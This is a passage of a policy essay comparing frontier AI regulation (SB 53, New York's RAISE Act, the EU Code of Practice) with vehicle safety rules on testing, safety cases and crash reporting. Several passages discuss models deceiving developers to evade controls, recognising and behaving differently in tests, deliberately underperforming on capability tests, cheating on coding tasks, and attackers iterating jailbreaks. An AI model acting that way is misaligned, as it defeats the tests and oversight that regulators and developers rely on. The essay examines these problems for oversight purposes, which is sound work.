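The EU's Code is much more demanding. Signatories must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and the manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. For each risk, they must define measurable tiers, including at least one that their model has not reached. They must then test the model, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and allow a safety margin in case the tests missed something. If the risk is unacceptable, they must add protections and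 repeat the assessment before going ahead.

The developer still decides which risks are acceptable, and may express its risk estimates as words such as "moderate" instead of numbers. But the Code requires the developer's testing and risk estimates to be at least "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice. A developer that tests much less thoroughly than its leading competitors could therefore breach the Code even if it follows its own framework.

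### Who sees the evidence

In California, anyone can read the frameworks and transparency reports. Developers may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments of risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. SB 53 does not entitle the office to see the tests behind those summaries. New York's office will receive similar summaries, but it can write rules that require more information.

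In Europe, officials see much more than the public does. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, receives the full framework of each developer that has signed the Commission's Code, along with a detailed report on each model. The Code requires this report to include all the test results needed to understand the risks, explain how the developer ran and scored the tests, and provide at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The developer must also justify its decision to proceed and list the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate that justification. Officials can therefore compare the developer's claims with some of the underlying evidence. The public gets only a summary, and only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

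The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the model's release. The developer can deliver it on the release date, or up to 15 business days later if the office believes the developer is acting in good faith. A developer that uses the extra time must immediately submit a shorter report explaining why it is proceeding. In Germany, the KBA examines a driverless vehicle's documents before anyone may operate it.

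### Incident reports and whistleblowers

A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York. Both states require developers to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if they discover an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Code's deadlines range from two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

The definitions of an incident differ more than the deadlines. The two state laws require a developer to report the theft of a frontier model's weights only if the theft results in death or injury. The Code requires a report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, even if nobody has been hurt. The European rule is better, because authorities can do little to contain a stolen model if they learn of the theft only after it has injured someone. The state laws do cover one kind of incident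 without any injury, in which a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls and materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Employees may be the only people who know whether a developer has followed its framework. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the authorities or certain colleagues. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, for instance, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously within the company. These protections do not cover contractors, and staff in other jobs must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

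### What a false statement costs

SB 53 forbids all frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their frameworks. A large developer that violates either ban or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The penalty does not apply to smaller frontier developers.

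A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. New York's limit is also $1 million for a first violation and rises to $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the amendment cut these figures from $10 million and $30 million. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, including for giving the Commission misleading information. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

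Both state laws excuse a false statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. This is sensible for a young science, because developers would otherwise have reason to say as little as possible about uncertain risks. Federal vehicle law makes a similar allowance for carmakers that took reasonable care, but they must still recall the faulty cars. Neither state AI law requires a developer to repair or withdraw a model that it was honestly mistaken about.

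### High-risk AI systems in the EU

The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job or loan applicants. These rules are closer to a carmaker's self-certification. The Act sets requirements, including for data quality, accuracy and human oversight. For most of the uses it lists, the system's maker assesses its own product, signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, the label found on toys and electrical goods in Europe. An independent body must assess some biometric systems, and also AI in products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices.

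These duties do not apply yet. The EU asked standards organisations to turn the Act's general requirements into technical standards, and the Commission proposed a delay partly because that work fell behind schedule. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

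### Certifying to a public standard or following one's own policy

An American carmaker certifies that its car meets a government standard that applies to every manufacturer, whereas a frontier developer mostly attests that it follows a policy it wrote itself. This is the most important difference between the two systems, because it determines what the public can learn from a true statement.

Suppose one developer promises not to release a model that could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus until outside experts have tried and failed to defeat its safeguards. A competitor promises only to "consider appropriate safeguards". Both then release equally dangerous models with the same weak safeguards and no outside testing. Under SB 53, the first developer has broken its framework, while the second may have complied with its own. The brake standard for cars, by contrast, applies regardless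 of what a manufacturer has promised, so two cars that each need 80 metres to stop from 100 km/h both fail it.

NHTSA can also act against a dangerous defect that no standard covers. SB 53 and the RAISE Act give regulators no such power over AI models. A developer that follows a weak framework and describes it truthfully could comply with both laws even if its model caused a disaster, although the victims might still be able to sue for damages. The AI Act comes closer, because the Act itself imposes the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk. The European Commission's Code states that following it does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act.

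Even so, a framework under SB 53 is worth more than the voluntary safety self-assessments that NHTSA invites from developers of automated vehicles, because a large frontier developer must publish its framework and California can sue the developer for not following it.

### Why lawmakers might start with publication

Supporters of this approach point first to how little anyone knows about the most severe risks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the International AI Safety Report, a review by nearly 100 experts, on the "evidence dilemma". Acting early on limited evidence might be useless or unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence might leave society unprepared. A duty to publish is a reasonable response because it is a fairly small burden if the risks turn out to be small, and it gives lawmakers information they will need if the risks are large.

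Detailed rules also become outdated quickly, and agencies can be slow to write them, as NHTSA was with its brake standard. An AI developer can revise its framework as soon as it discovers a new danger, and California requires a review at least once a year. Under the Code, a developer that deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its case for release must complete a new risk assessment before releasing the change. California's driverless car permits have no such rule for new driving software, so in this respect the Code has kept up with its technology better than the permit system.

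Publication also gives the authorities something to enforce. Several leading developers had published safety frameworks before any law required it, but could abandon those frameworks with little legal risk. SB 53 turned these voluntary policies into binding commitments without the state having to write technical rules. A developer that wrote its own rule cannot easily argue in court that the rule was unworkable.

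Anthropic's support for SB 53 suggests that at least one major developer expected to be able to comply. But a company that already has a framework gives up little when the law makes its competitors write one. Two business associations, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill.

### Promising less

A developer can reduce its legal risk under the state laws by promising less. The attorney general can sue much more easily over a specific commitment than a vague one, so a cautious lawyer might advise replacing "we will not release" with "we will consider". Developers can also change their frameworks at any time. SB 53 requires them to publish and justify a material change within 30 days, so a company under pressure from competitors could weaken a commitment, release a model and explain the change afterwards.

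Defenders can reply that a company that weakens its commitments has to do so in public, where its employees, customers and legislators can compare the old and new versions and judge the reasons given. The framework must still address all ten subjects, and claiming more protection than it provides could count as a misleading statement. Publicity is a useful restraint when a single company lowers its standards, but a much weaker one if the whole industry does, because customers then have no stricter developer to turn to.

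A legal minimum is a better answer. The Code already sets a partial minimum, since signatories cannot leave biological weapons out of their assessments or use outdated tests. In May 2026, New York state senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the RAISE Act, introduced *Senate Bill 10456* (2026), which would require the new state office to set minimum standards for developers' frameworks by July 2028 and review them every year.

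Gounardes also introduced a New York State Senate bill on outside verification, *An Act to amend the general business law*. The verifier would check whether a developer follows its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass easily. The developer would also hire the verifier, much as German manufacturers usually choose the technical service that tests their vehicles.

Minimum standards would deal with the problem more directly, but they would require the state to make the technical judgements that SB 53 leaves to developers. New York's office would have to decide how much catastrophic risk is unreasonable and what evidence would show that a model stays below that level.

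## Can safe behaviour be written down as a test?

A minimum standard is of little use without a test to show who meets it. Engineers have such a test for brakes. Supporters of the four approaches disagree about whether anyone could write one for driving software, and disagree even more about one for a general-purpose AI model.

### What makes a standard testable

In *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation*, a 1972 case about airbags, the judges explained that the Safety Act requires objective standards because manufacturers must ensure that their own cars comply and face substantial penalties if they don't. The judges reasoned that without a defined test, a manufacturer cannot be sure that the government's results will match its own. They defined an objective test as one that gives identical results whenever someone exactly duplicates its conditions, and that relies on instrument readings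 instead of people's opinions.

The crash-test dummy in that case did not qualify, partly because its specification allowed the neck to be anything from very stiff to very flexible, and the neck affects the forces on the dummy's head.

The brake test meets the judges' definition because the standard fixes its conditions in detail. A car that stops within 70 metres on the track will also stop in about the same distance on any road with a similar surface, so half a dozen stops are good evidence about thousands of others.

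Competent driving is harder to test on both counts. Two experienced driving examiners might disagree about whether a car should slow down for a pedestrian who is standing at the kerb looking at a phone. And software that gives way to that pedestrian at noon may fail to detect the same person in a dark coat at dusk.

NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) divides automated driving into four functions: sensing the surroundings, perceiving what is there, planning a path and controlling the car. The brake standard measures only part of the last one. Most FMVSS assume a human driver (Congressional Research Service, 2026), who performs the other three. Uber's car in Tempe failed at two of those three, perception and planning.

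People get driving licences after a short test that depends on an examiner's judgement. But the examiner can assume much about a person that nobody can assume about software, such as that a driver who stops for an ordinary pedestrian will also stop for one in a chicken costume.

### The trouble with an obstacle course

In 2018 the Department of Transportation suggested that a driving standard might use obstacle courses, with dummy vehicles and pedestrians appearing at different speeds, distances and angles. Two years later, NHTSA concluded that such a course might be necessary but would probably not be sufficient. It wrote that no course could "come close to replicating the infinite number of driving scenarios" that the software would face.

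Developers can train their software to pass a fixed test course without making it any better at driving elsewhere. Changing the course at random means that luck affects the result. If a car had to handle at least 95 of 100 randomly chosen situations, software that can handle exactly 95 percent of all such situations would pass about 62 percent of the time. Developers could leave a margin, as manufacturers do with brakes, since software that handles 99 percent would pass almost every time. But the situations still have to come from a list, which may omit some that lead to fatal crashes.

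NHTSA has also studied a more mathematical approach, called the "instantaneous safety metric". It takes a snapshot of traffic, calculates the paths each road user could physically take in a short period, and identifies which combinations end in a crash. A later version assumes that the automated car responds in the best possible way while everyone else makes the worst possible choices. The metric could be an objective measure of how close a car's driving brings it to danger, but it would not determine whether the car should obey a police officer who waves it through a red light.

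In 2020 NHTSA thought it was probably too soon to decide on a driving standard, because it had no mature vehicles to buy and test, and too little data to know which abilities to regulate. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation agreed. NHTSA also cited its own failure in the 1970s, when it required lorries with air brakes to stop in much shorter distances without locking their wheels, which in effect forced manufacturers to install antilock computers. The computers proved unreliable, some lorries lost their brakes entirely, and a federal appeals court struck down the requirements.

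That is a good reason not to regulate a technology before it works, but it is a weaker reason to wait in 2026, when Waymo has driven well over 100 million miles with no one in the driver's seat.

### The standard NHTSA plans to write

NHTSA announced on 10 March 2026 that it had begun work on performance requirements for automated driving systems. It expects the work to produce one or more FMVSS, which must be objective, as it acknowledges in *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). Under the plan, which appears in the federal regulatory agenda, NHTSA would identify "behavioral competencies", assess them with repeatable tests, and choose metrics to predict and track the safety outcomes associated with each one.

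The first step is an advance notice, in which the agency asks for comments before it proposes a rule. The agenda scheduled the notice for October 2026. In early September the department was still developing it, according to Fischer.

Jonathan Morrison, NHTSA's Administrator, said in a July interview that he wanted manufacturers to "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements". Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that officials hope to finish the rulemaking before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. That would be fast for NHTSA, which spent almost ten years on its brake standard and has not yet settled how to measure driving. In a March report to Congress, NHTSA (2026) described continuing research into simulation, track tests that mix real and virtual objects, and objective ways to choose which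 situations to test.

To speed up the work, NHTSA is funding a consortium called A2SCEND with SAE Industry Technologies Consortia. The agency will provide $5 million over three years to bring experts together and gather data, according to its 30 July announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. Three years from the announcement is July 2029, six months after Trump's term ends, so NHTSA may have to finish its rule without the consortium's final results.

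According to the Eno Center for Transportation, the campaign group Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety responded that the consortium should not substitute for binding requirements made through the usual federal process. The concern is reasonable because the companies that the standard would bind hold much of the relevant data and expertise.

### A fault without a standard

On 8 July 2026 NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless vehicles about "a clear pattern" of their cars interfering with emergency crews. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Morrison, who signed the letter, denied that emergency scenes were rare "edge cases" and called the problem a "functional insufficiency". Engineers use that term when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate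 for the situation. Testing the individual parts may not reveal the problem, because nothing has broken.

The letter named no company, but the details pointed to Waymo, according to The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*. NHTSA promised to arrange meetings by the end of the month to hear the developers' solutions, and to use its enforcement powers against those that did not address significant safety concerns. But as Fischer notes, NHTSA defined no performance standard. It told developers that their cars must not obstruct a fire engine, but not how far away a car should stop, how quickly it should respond when a firefighter waves it on, or how many failures in a thousand encounters would be acceptable.

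Some of this could become a test. NHTSA could park a fire engine across a lane with its lights flashing, send a car towards it at 50 km/h and require the car to stop at least 20 metres short. Any competent laboratory could repeat that. Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a bill in late July that would give NHTSA two years to set minimum standards for how automated vehicles support emergency crews. A track test would still omit many of the difficulties of a real fire, such as drifting smoke, hoses across the road and firefighters too busy to look up.

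### Arguing that a car is safe

A safety case can be used when it is impossible to test every situation. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* defines it as a structured argument that a system or technology is safe. The company states its claims, presents its evidence and explains why the evidence supports the claims. Britain adopted safety cases for offshore oil after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. A British platform's operator must submit its case to the safety regulator and cannot run the platform until the regulator accepts it.

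Suppose a robotaxi company claims that its cars will not seriously obstruct firefighters at a fire. It cannot test this directly, so it divides the claim into smaller ones:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognises a fire scene from lights, cones, smoke or hoses. | 300 track runs without a miss, and recordings of real fires that the developers did not use in training | The recordings include few fires at night or in rain. |
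| Once it recognises the scene, it stops short or takes another route. | Simulations of many street layouts, checked against the track runs | The simulated smoke is thinner than real smoke. |
| If a car still gets in the way, the company's staff move it within two minutes. | Drills with the fire service and records of past calls | A power cut strands hundreds of cars at once. |

The company argues that a car can get in the way only by missing the scene or responding badly to it, and that the third claim limits the harm if either happens. A reviewer can question each step. The 300 successful runs don't rule out a car that misses one scene in 100, which would have about a 5 percent chance of completing them all (0.99³⁰⁰). At that rate, a fleet that encountered 1,000 emergency scenes a month would miss about ten. The company would need more runs, or stronger evidence that its staff could move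 the cars. Waymo's experience in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025 would be strong evidence against the third claim.

A safety case can expose gaps that a pass mark would hide, but the people writing it usually want it to succeed. Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss of a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. Those responsible had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for decades.

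### A safety case that nobody has to read

The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, a bill that Representative Bob Latta introduced in the U.S. House in February, would bar manufacturers from selling an automated driving system without a safety case that supports their conclusion that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The safety case would describe the hardware, software and operating domain, analyse the hazards, and give the criteria the manufacturer used to judge the system's performance. It would also explain how the vehicle meets a list of competencies, including obeying local traffic law and responding to pedestrians, school buses and emergency vehicles. NHTSA would have until 30 September 2027 to issue a Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard requiring a safety case for each version of the system.

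The bill avoids the problem of objectivity by changing what the manufacturer certifies. It would let NHTSA set "objective content requirements" for a safety case and a procedure for certifying that the case is complete. An inspector can check objectively whether a document contains a hazard analysis, but it is harder to check whether the analysis is right. The manufacturer would also choose its own criteria for acceptable performance, unless NHTSA used its power under the bill to define the competencies more precisely.

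Nobody would have to review the safety case before the vehicle went on sale, and the manufacturer would have to hand it over only if NHTSA asked. In January testimony on a draft of the bill, Brooks (2026), head of the consumer group Center for Auto Safety, compared the safety case to a quiz that manufacturers "write themselves, grade themselves, and never have to turn in". The comparison is slightly unfair because, as he acknowledged, NHTSA could demand the document. A manufacturer that expects an investigator to read its safety case after a crash has some reason to write an honest one, but by the time of the crash the public would already have been exposed to the risk.

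The bill would also stop states from prohibiting the sale of a system whose manufacturer has developed a safety case. California's DMV reviews a company's safety case before granting a permit. If courts applied the bill's restriction to those permits, companies could rely on an unreviewed safety case instead.

A House subcommittee advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February, according to Bill Sponsor's record, *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026). Debbie Dingell, the Democratic co-sponsor, withdrew her sponsorship and voted against it, Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported. The House's main transport funding bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, does not include the SELF DRIVE Act but has similar provisions for driverless lorries. Those provisions rely on a manufacturer-led safety case instead of a federal safety standard, and would let federal officials override stricter state laws. Over the summer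 the Eno Center for Transportation thought Congress was unlikely to pass rules for passenger vehicles in the current session.

Safety cases may be examined more closely outside the United States. On 24 June 2026 the United States joined China, Japan and Europe in voting for a global United Nations regulation on automated driving. According to NHTSA, the draft required manufacturers to submit a valid safety case and monitor their vehicles after deployment. In countries with type approval, an authority can examine the safety case before the vehicle goes on sale. NHTSA would have to fit the same requirement into a standard stated in objective terms.

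### Why general-purpose AI may be impossible to certify

Sceptics about certifying AI models first point to the operating domain. NHTSA reasoned in 2020 that it makes sense to test a driving system below 30 miles per hour if it works only below that speed. A general-purpose model has no such limit. It may draft a tenant's letter, repair a hospital's software and answer a chemistry question, so no list of test situations can represent everything people will ask of it.

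Even for the narrower task of driving, formal proofs of safety can't be expected at this stage, according to *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, a survey of research and regulation by Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024). One reason is that the behaviour of these complex AI systems depends on the data they learned from and the data they encounter in use.

Most road users are trying to avoid a crash, whereas some AI users are trying to cause harm. Suppose one request in a million gets past a model's safeguards. A test of 10,000 random requests would have only about a 1 percent chance of finding one. But attackers search for such requests deliberately. They study what nearly worked, change it and try again, and once one of them succeeds, others can copy the request. An average failure rate measured on ordinary users' requests is therefore a poor guide to the danger.

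The developer often does not build the final product either. Other companies connect the model to their own data and tools, or fine-tune it (train it further for a particular task). Ullrich and colleagues point out that fine-tuning changes a model's weights and makes earlier validation obsolete. The developer's own updates create the same problem. A carmaker may sell a car with the same brakes for years, but AI developers release new versions every few months or more often, so a thorough assessment of one version may not be finished before the next appears.

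The most awkward problem is that a model may recognise a test. Models sometimes write, during a test, that they seem to be in one. Suppose a developer puts two versions of a model through a simulated scenario in which they could attack another company's computers. The newer version attacks less often, but it also states more often that it is in a test. The developer cannot tell from the lower attack rate alone whether the newer version is better behaved in general or attacked less because it recognised the test.

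An objective test in the Chrysler judges' sense depends on the product behaving the same whether or not anyone is testing it. Volkswagen's engineers programmed its cars to behave differently during tests, but an AI model might learn to do this without anyone intending it.

These objections rule out, for now, a meaningful certificate that a general-purpose model is simply "safe", but they are weaker against more limited certificates.

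### What a developer could still certify

A developer could certify something narrower, for example that a particular version of its model refused at least 99 percent of a government laboratory's secret set of dangerous requests. Carmakers similarly certify brakes and lamps instead of "safety". Keeping the requests secret would make it harder to train the model for the test, but the developer would also be less certain of passing.

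Narrow tests can also help people compare models. Suppose two models attempt the same programming tasks, and one cheats in 1 percent of attempts while the other cheats in half. That difference would help a customer choose between them, even though neither figure predicts how often the model would cheat in the customer's own work.

Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability more reliably than they can show that it lacks one. If a model fails to write a working cyberattack, the testers may not have found the right instructions, or the model may have deliberately done badly. A certificate that a model lacks an ability is therefore only as reliable as the testers' attempts to draw that ability out.

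Restricting how people use a model would give it something closer to an operating domain. A developer might certify a version for summarising medical records within one hospital system, with no internet access and only staff as users. It could test that version against realistic records and offer the model's most dangerous abilities only to organisations whose identity and purpose it has checked. Ullrich and colleagues recommend a similar approach for driving software, in which the developer narrows the system's scope or changes its methods if monitoring shows that the assumptions behind the safety argument no longer hold. A restricted model loses some of the generality that makes it valuable. Restrictions also do little for a model whose weights anyone can download, since users can retrain the model and remove the restrictions.

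Safety cases are the most ambitious reply because they can cover the whole system. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four kinds of argument a developer might make: that its AI is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the AI would behave well even though it could cause one, or, for more advanced systems, that credible AI advisers judge it safe.

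The first argument is the easiest to support with tests, but it fails as models become more capable. In 2026, the evaluation group METR tentatively agreed that the catastrophic risk from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low, still mainly because their capabilities were limited. A developer that relied on controls instead would need evidence that they hold against determined attackers and possibly against the model itself. A developer that relied on the model's good behaviour would have to show that the behaviour continues when the model does not think anyone is testing it.

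OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases. The company requires a review before its staff can use a research model, and another before the model is released. This is better than testing only before public release, because a dangerous model could cause harm while only employees are using it. But OpenAI decides whether its own safety case is good enough unless someone outside the company has the right to read and reject it. Safety cases under the SELF DRIVE Act have the same weakness.

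The EU's Code of Practice already requires something similar to a safety case, including a list of conditions that would invalidate the developer's reasons for releasing a model. A developer could state some of those conditions as test results, such as a success rate above 5 percent on a named cyberattack test. Choosing the 5 percent limit would still require judgement, but a laboratory could check objectively whether the model had exceeded it.

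## Does mandatory incident reporting reveal the failures?

If no test before sale can cover every situation driving software will encounter, regulators have to learn from what happens on the road. Before 2021, manufacturers sent NHTSA reports on some deaths and injuries, but only every three months and only if someone had alleged a defect. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that those reports did not identify which vehicles had driving software. In June 2021 the agency issued the Standing General Order to get this information directly from the companies.

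### What companies have to report

The order binds only the companies NHTSA names in it. There were 106 in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), including carmakers, software developers, parts suppliers and operators of driverless fleets. Private owners and independent dealers do not have to report.

A company must report certain crashes on public roads if the driving software was in use at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. Without the 30-second window, a company could leave out a crash in which the software handed control to a surprised driver two seconds before impact. A car can also count as involved without touching anything, such as when it brakes for no reason and the two cars behind it collide.

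What the company must report, and how quickly, depends on the level of automation and the damage:

| Result of the crash | Level 2 | Automated driving system |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an air bag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Within five days | Within five days |
| A tow truck removes a vehicle | No report | Within five days |
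| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | No report | By the 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, but the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | By the 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the automated car | No report | No report |

The deadlines run from the day the company receives notice of the crash, which can come from a customer complaint, a lawsuit or a news story. The company must report even unverified allegations, because NHTSA wants to hear about crashes while the evidence is fresh.

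NHTSA publishes the reports every month. A company may ask it to keep three items confidential: the version of the driving software, whether the car was within its operating domain, and the written account of what happened.

A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty. Each violation can cost it as much as $27,874 a day, and the maximum for a series of related violations is $139,356,994. At the full daily rate, penalties for a single missing report would take almost 14 years to reach that maximum, but penalties for 100 missing reports would reach it in about 50 days. The penalty therefore threatens a company that systematically hides crashes much more than one that overlooks a single crash.

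### What the 2025 amendment dropped

The current reporting rules took effect on 16 June 2025. Until then, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes and had to send an update within ten days. They also had to report every crash of an automated driving system, however minor, and file a report each month even if nothing had happened. Several companies often reported the same crash, but now one report is enough unless another company has materially different information.

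*NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (Wolfe, 2025) quotes NHTSA's chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, as saying the changes would let companies "spend less time on unnecessary process while still advancing safety". The agency estimates that the industry now spends 19,208 hours a year on reporting, down from 31,319.

Most of these cuts probably do little harm. NHTSA found that it often did not follow up a one-day report for several days, and that most companies contacted it directly after a particularly noteworthy crash. Duplicate reports sometimes confused its investigators. Removing towing as a reason to report a Level 2 crash is harder to defend. If driver assistance steers a car into a barrier and wrecks it, the manufacturer no longer has to tell NHTSA unless an air bag deploys, someone goes to hospital or the crash meets another of the remaining criteria.

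The reporting burden was already modest. NHTSA expects about 9,600 reports and updates a year and estimates that each takes two hours to prepare. It puts the industry's total labour cost at about $2.4 million a year, or roughly $250 a report.

The order is also temporary. NHTSA issued the current version on 24 April 2025, and it will expire in April 2028 unless the agency renews or replaces it. The law firm Honigman reported that NHTSA planned to propose a permanent rule in November 2025, and that the proposal might require companies to disclose the size of their fleets and the miles they drive. In May 2026 the agency was still planning the rule. It had asked for approval to keep collecting reports in the meantime, and had declined to make the changes commenters suggested.

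### Tesla's cameras in glare and dust

The best evidence that the order works is an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system that relies entirely on cameras. NHTSA opened the investigation, PE24031, in October 2024 after finding four crashes in poor visibility in the reports companies filed under the order. It covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed this first stage on 18 March, lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. Seven have report numbers under the order. Tesla's software is supposed to detect when camera visibility is poor and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, it failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no warning until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, in which the software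 lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

NHTSA could hardly have found this pattern by testing cars before sale, because no federal standard covers what the cameras must detect. Individual crashes would not have revealed much either, since a police officer who attends a single crash at sunset may reasonably blame the driver. An investigator who has several similar reports can ask whether the software has a problem with glare.

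The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, and Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024. The next day Tesla began developing an update to the system that detects poor visibility. Having to report the crash may have prompted this work, or Tesla may have learned about the crash shortly before doing both. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had already been running it.

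The investigation has moved slowly. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis, which the agency must complete before it can seek a recall. The analysis covers 3.2 million vehicles, according to *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026). On 2 July, more than two and a half years after the fatal crash, NHTSA was still asking Tesla for more information (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). Reporting had brought the problem to NHTSA's attention but had not yet led to a recall.

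The order has also helped NHTSA investigate driverless cars. In May 2026 the agency opened an investigation of Avride, a robotaxi company operating in Texas, after reviewing the company's crash reports and footage of several incidents. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports that the investigation covers how the cars change lanes and how they respond to vehicles in or entering the lane ahead and to objects partly blocking it. Texas had no test for these basic driving skills.

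### Crashes that companies never hear about

A company can report only the crashes it knows about. Robotaxi operators usually learn of a crash at once because their cars carry many sensors and send data back. Most Level 2 cars belong to private owners, and some cannot transmit details of a crash. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer with good data may therefore report more crashes than one that relies on customers to call.

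Two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise driver assistance show how large this gap can be. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later when federal investigators contacted it. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate BlueCruise but had not designed that programme to transmit crash data. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* recounts both cases and argues that a manufacturer able to monitor its cars should have a duty to find and report their crashes.

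That would be an improvement, because the present rule gives manufacturers a reason to collect less data. A company that does so receives notice of fewer crashes, so it reports fewer and appears safer. Even a company with plenty of data can miss crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

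The order also requires reports only after a crash. On 23 September 2026 someone petitioned NHTSA to investigate Tesla's robotaxis for allegedly speeding in active school zones, with links to three videos. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records no crashes or injuries. If the allegation is true, the fault is serious, but Tesla would have had nothing to report under the order until a car crashed. Companies also had nothing to report under the order for many of the driverless cars that blocked fire engines or drove into closed construction zones.

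Commenters asked NHTSA to require reports of near-misses. The agency refused because of the extra work for companies. It can still learn about near-misses from complaints, videos and news stories, but only if a bystander notices the problem and reports it.

### Crashes that the public cannot read about

In October, Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* on a crash that killed a man. Tesla had told NHTSA that its driver assistance was in use, but had redacted details from the public version of its report. A month later, in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) found the same problem in federal records of further deaths.

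NHTSA receives the full text, so redaction does not stop it from investigating. Researchers, journalists and other road users see only the redacted version. They may learn that someone died while a Tesla's software was in use, but not whether the car failed to detect a lorry or its driver fell asleep. Consumer Reports accepts that some technical details are trade secrets, but thinks companies should rarely be able to keep the description of a crash on a public road confidential.

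Waymo's reports suggest that companies can manage without this protection. The company has generally left its descriptions readable, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee has used them in his newsletter *Understanding AI* to examine its most serious crashes. He concluded that other drivers had caused most of those crashes, so readable descriptions can help a company whose cars drive well.

### Counting crashes without counting miles

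The order does not require companies to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles drive, so the crash counts alone don't show whose vehicles crash more often. If one company reports 100 crashes in a year and its cars drove 50 million miles, it had two crashes per million miles. A company that reports only 20 crashes but whose cars drove 2 million miles had ten per million.

NHTSA replies that the order is an early-warning system and was never meant to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons. The agency can request mileage during an investigation. That approach is reasonable for an investigator, since several similar crashes in glare are worth examining however far the fleet has driven. But a regulator also needs mileage to decide which companies to investigate first, and the public needs it to know whether these cars are safer than human drivers. Companies already know their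 mileage, so adding one figure to a monthly report would take very little effort.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo publishes its own mileage and its own safety comparison with human drivers. In its latest analysis, which Fortune reported in November 2026, the company found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026.

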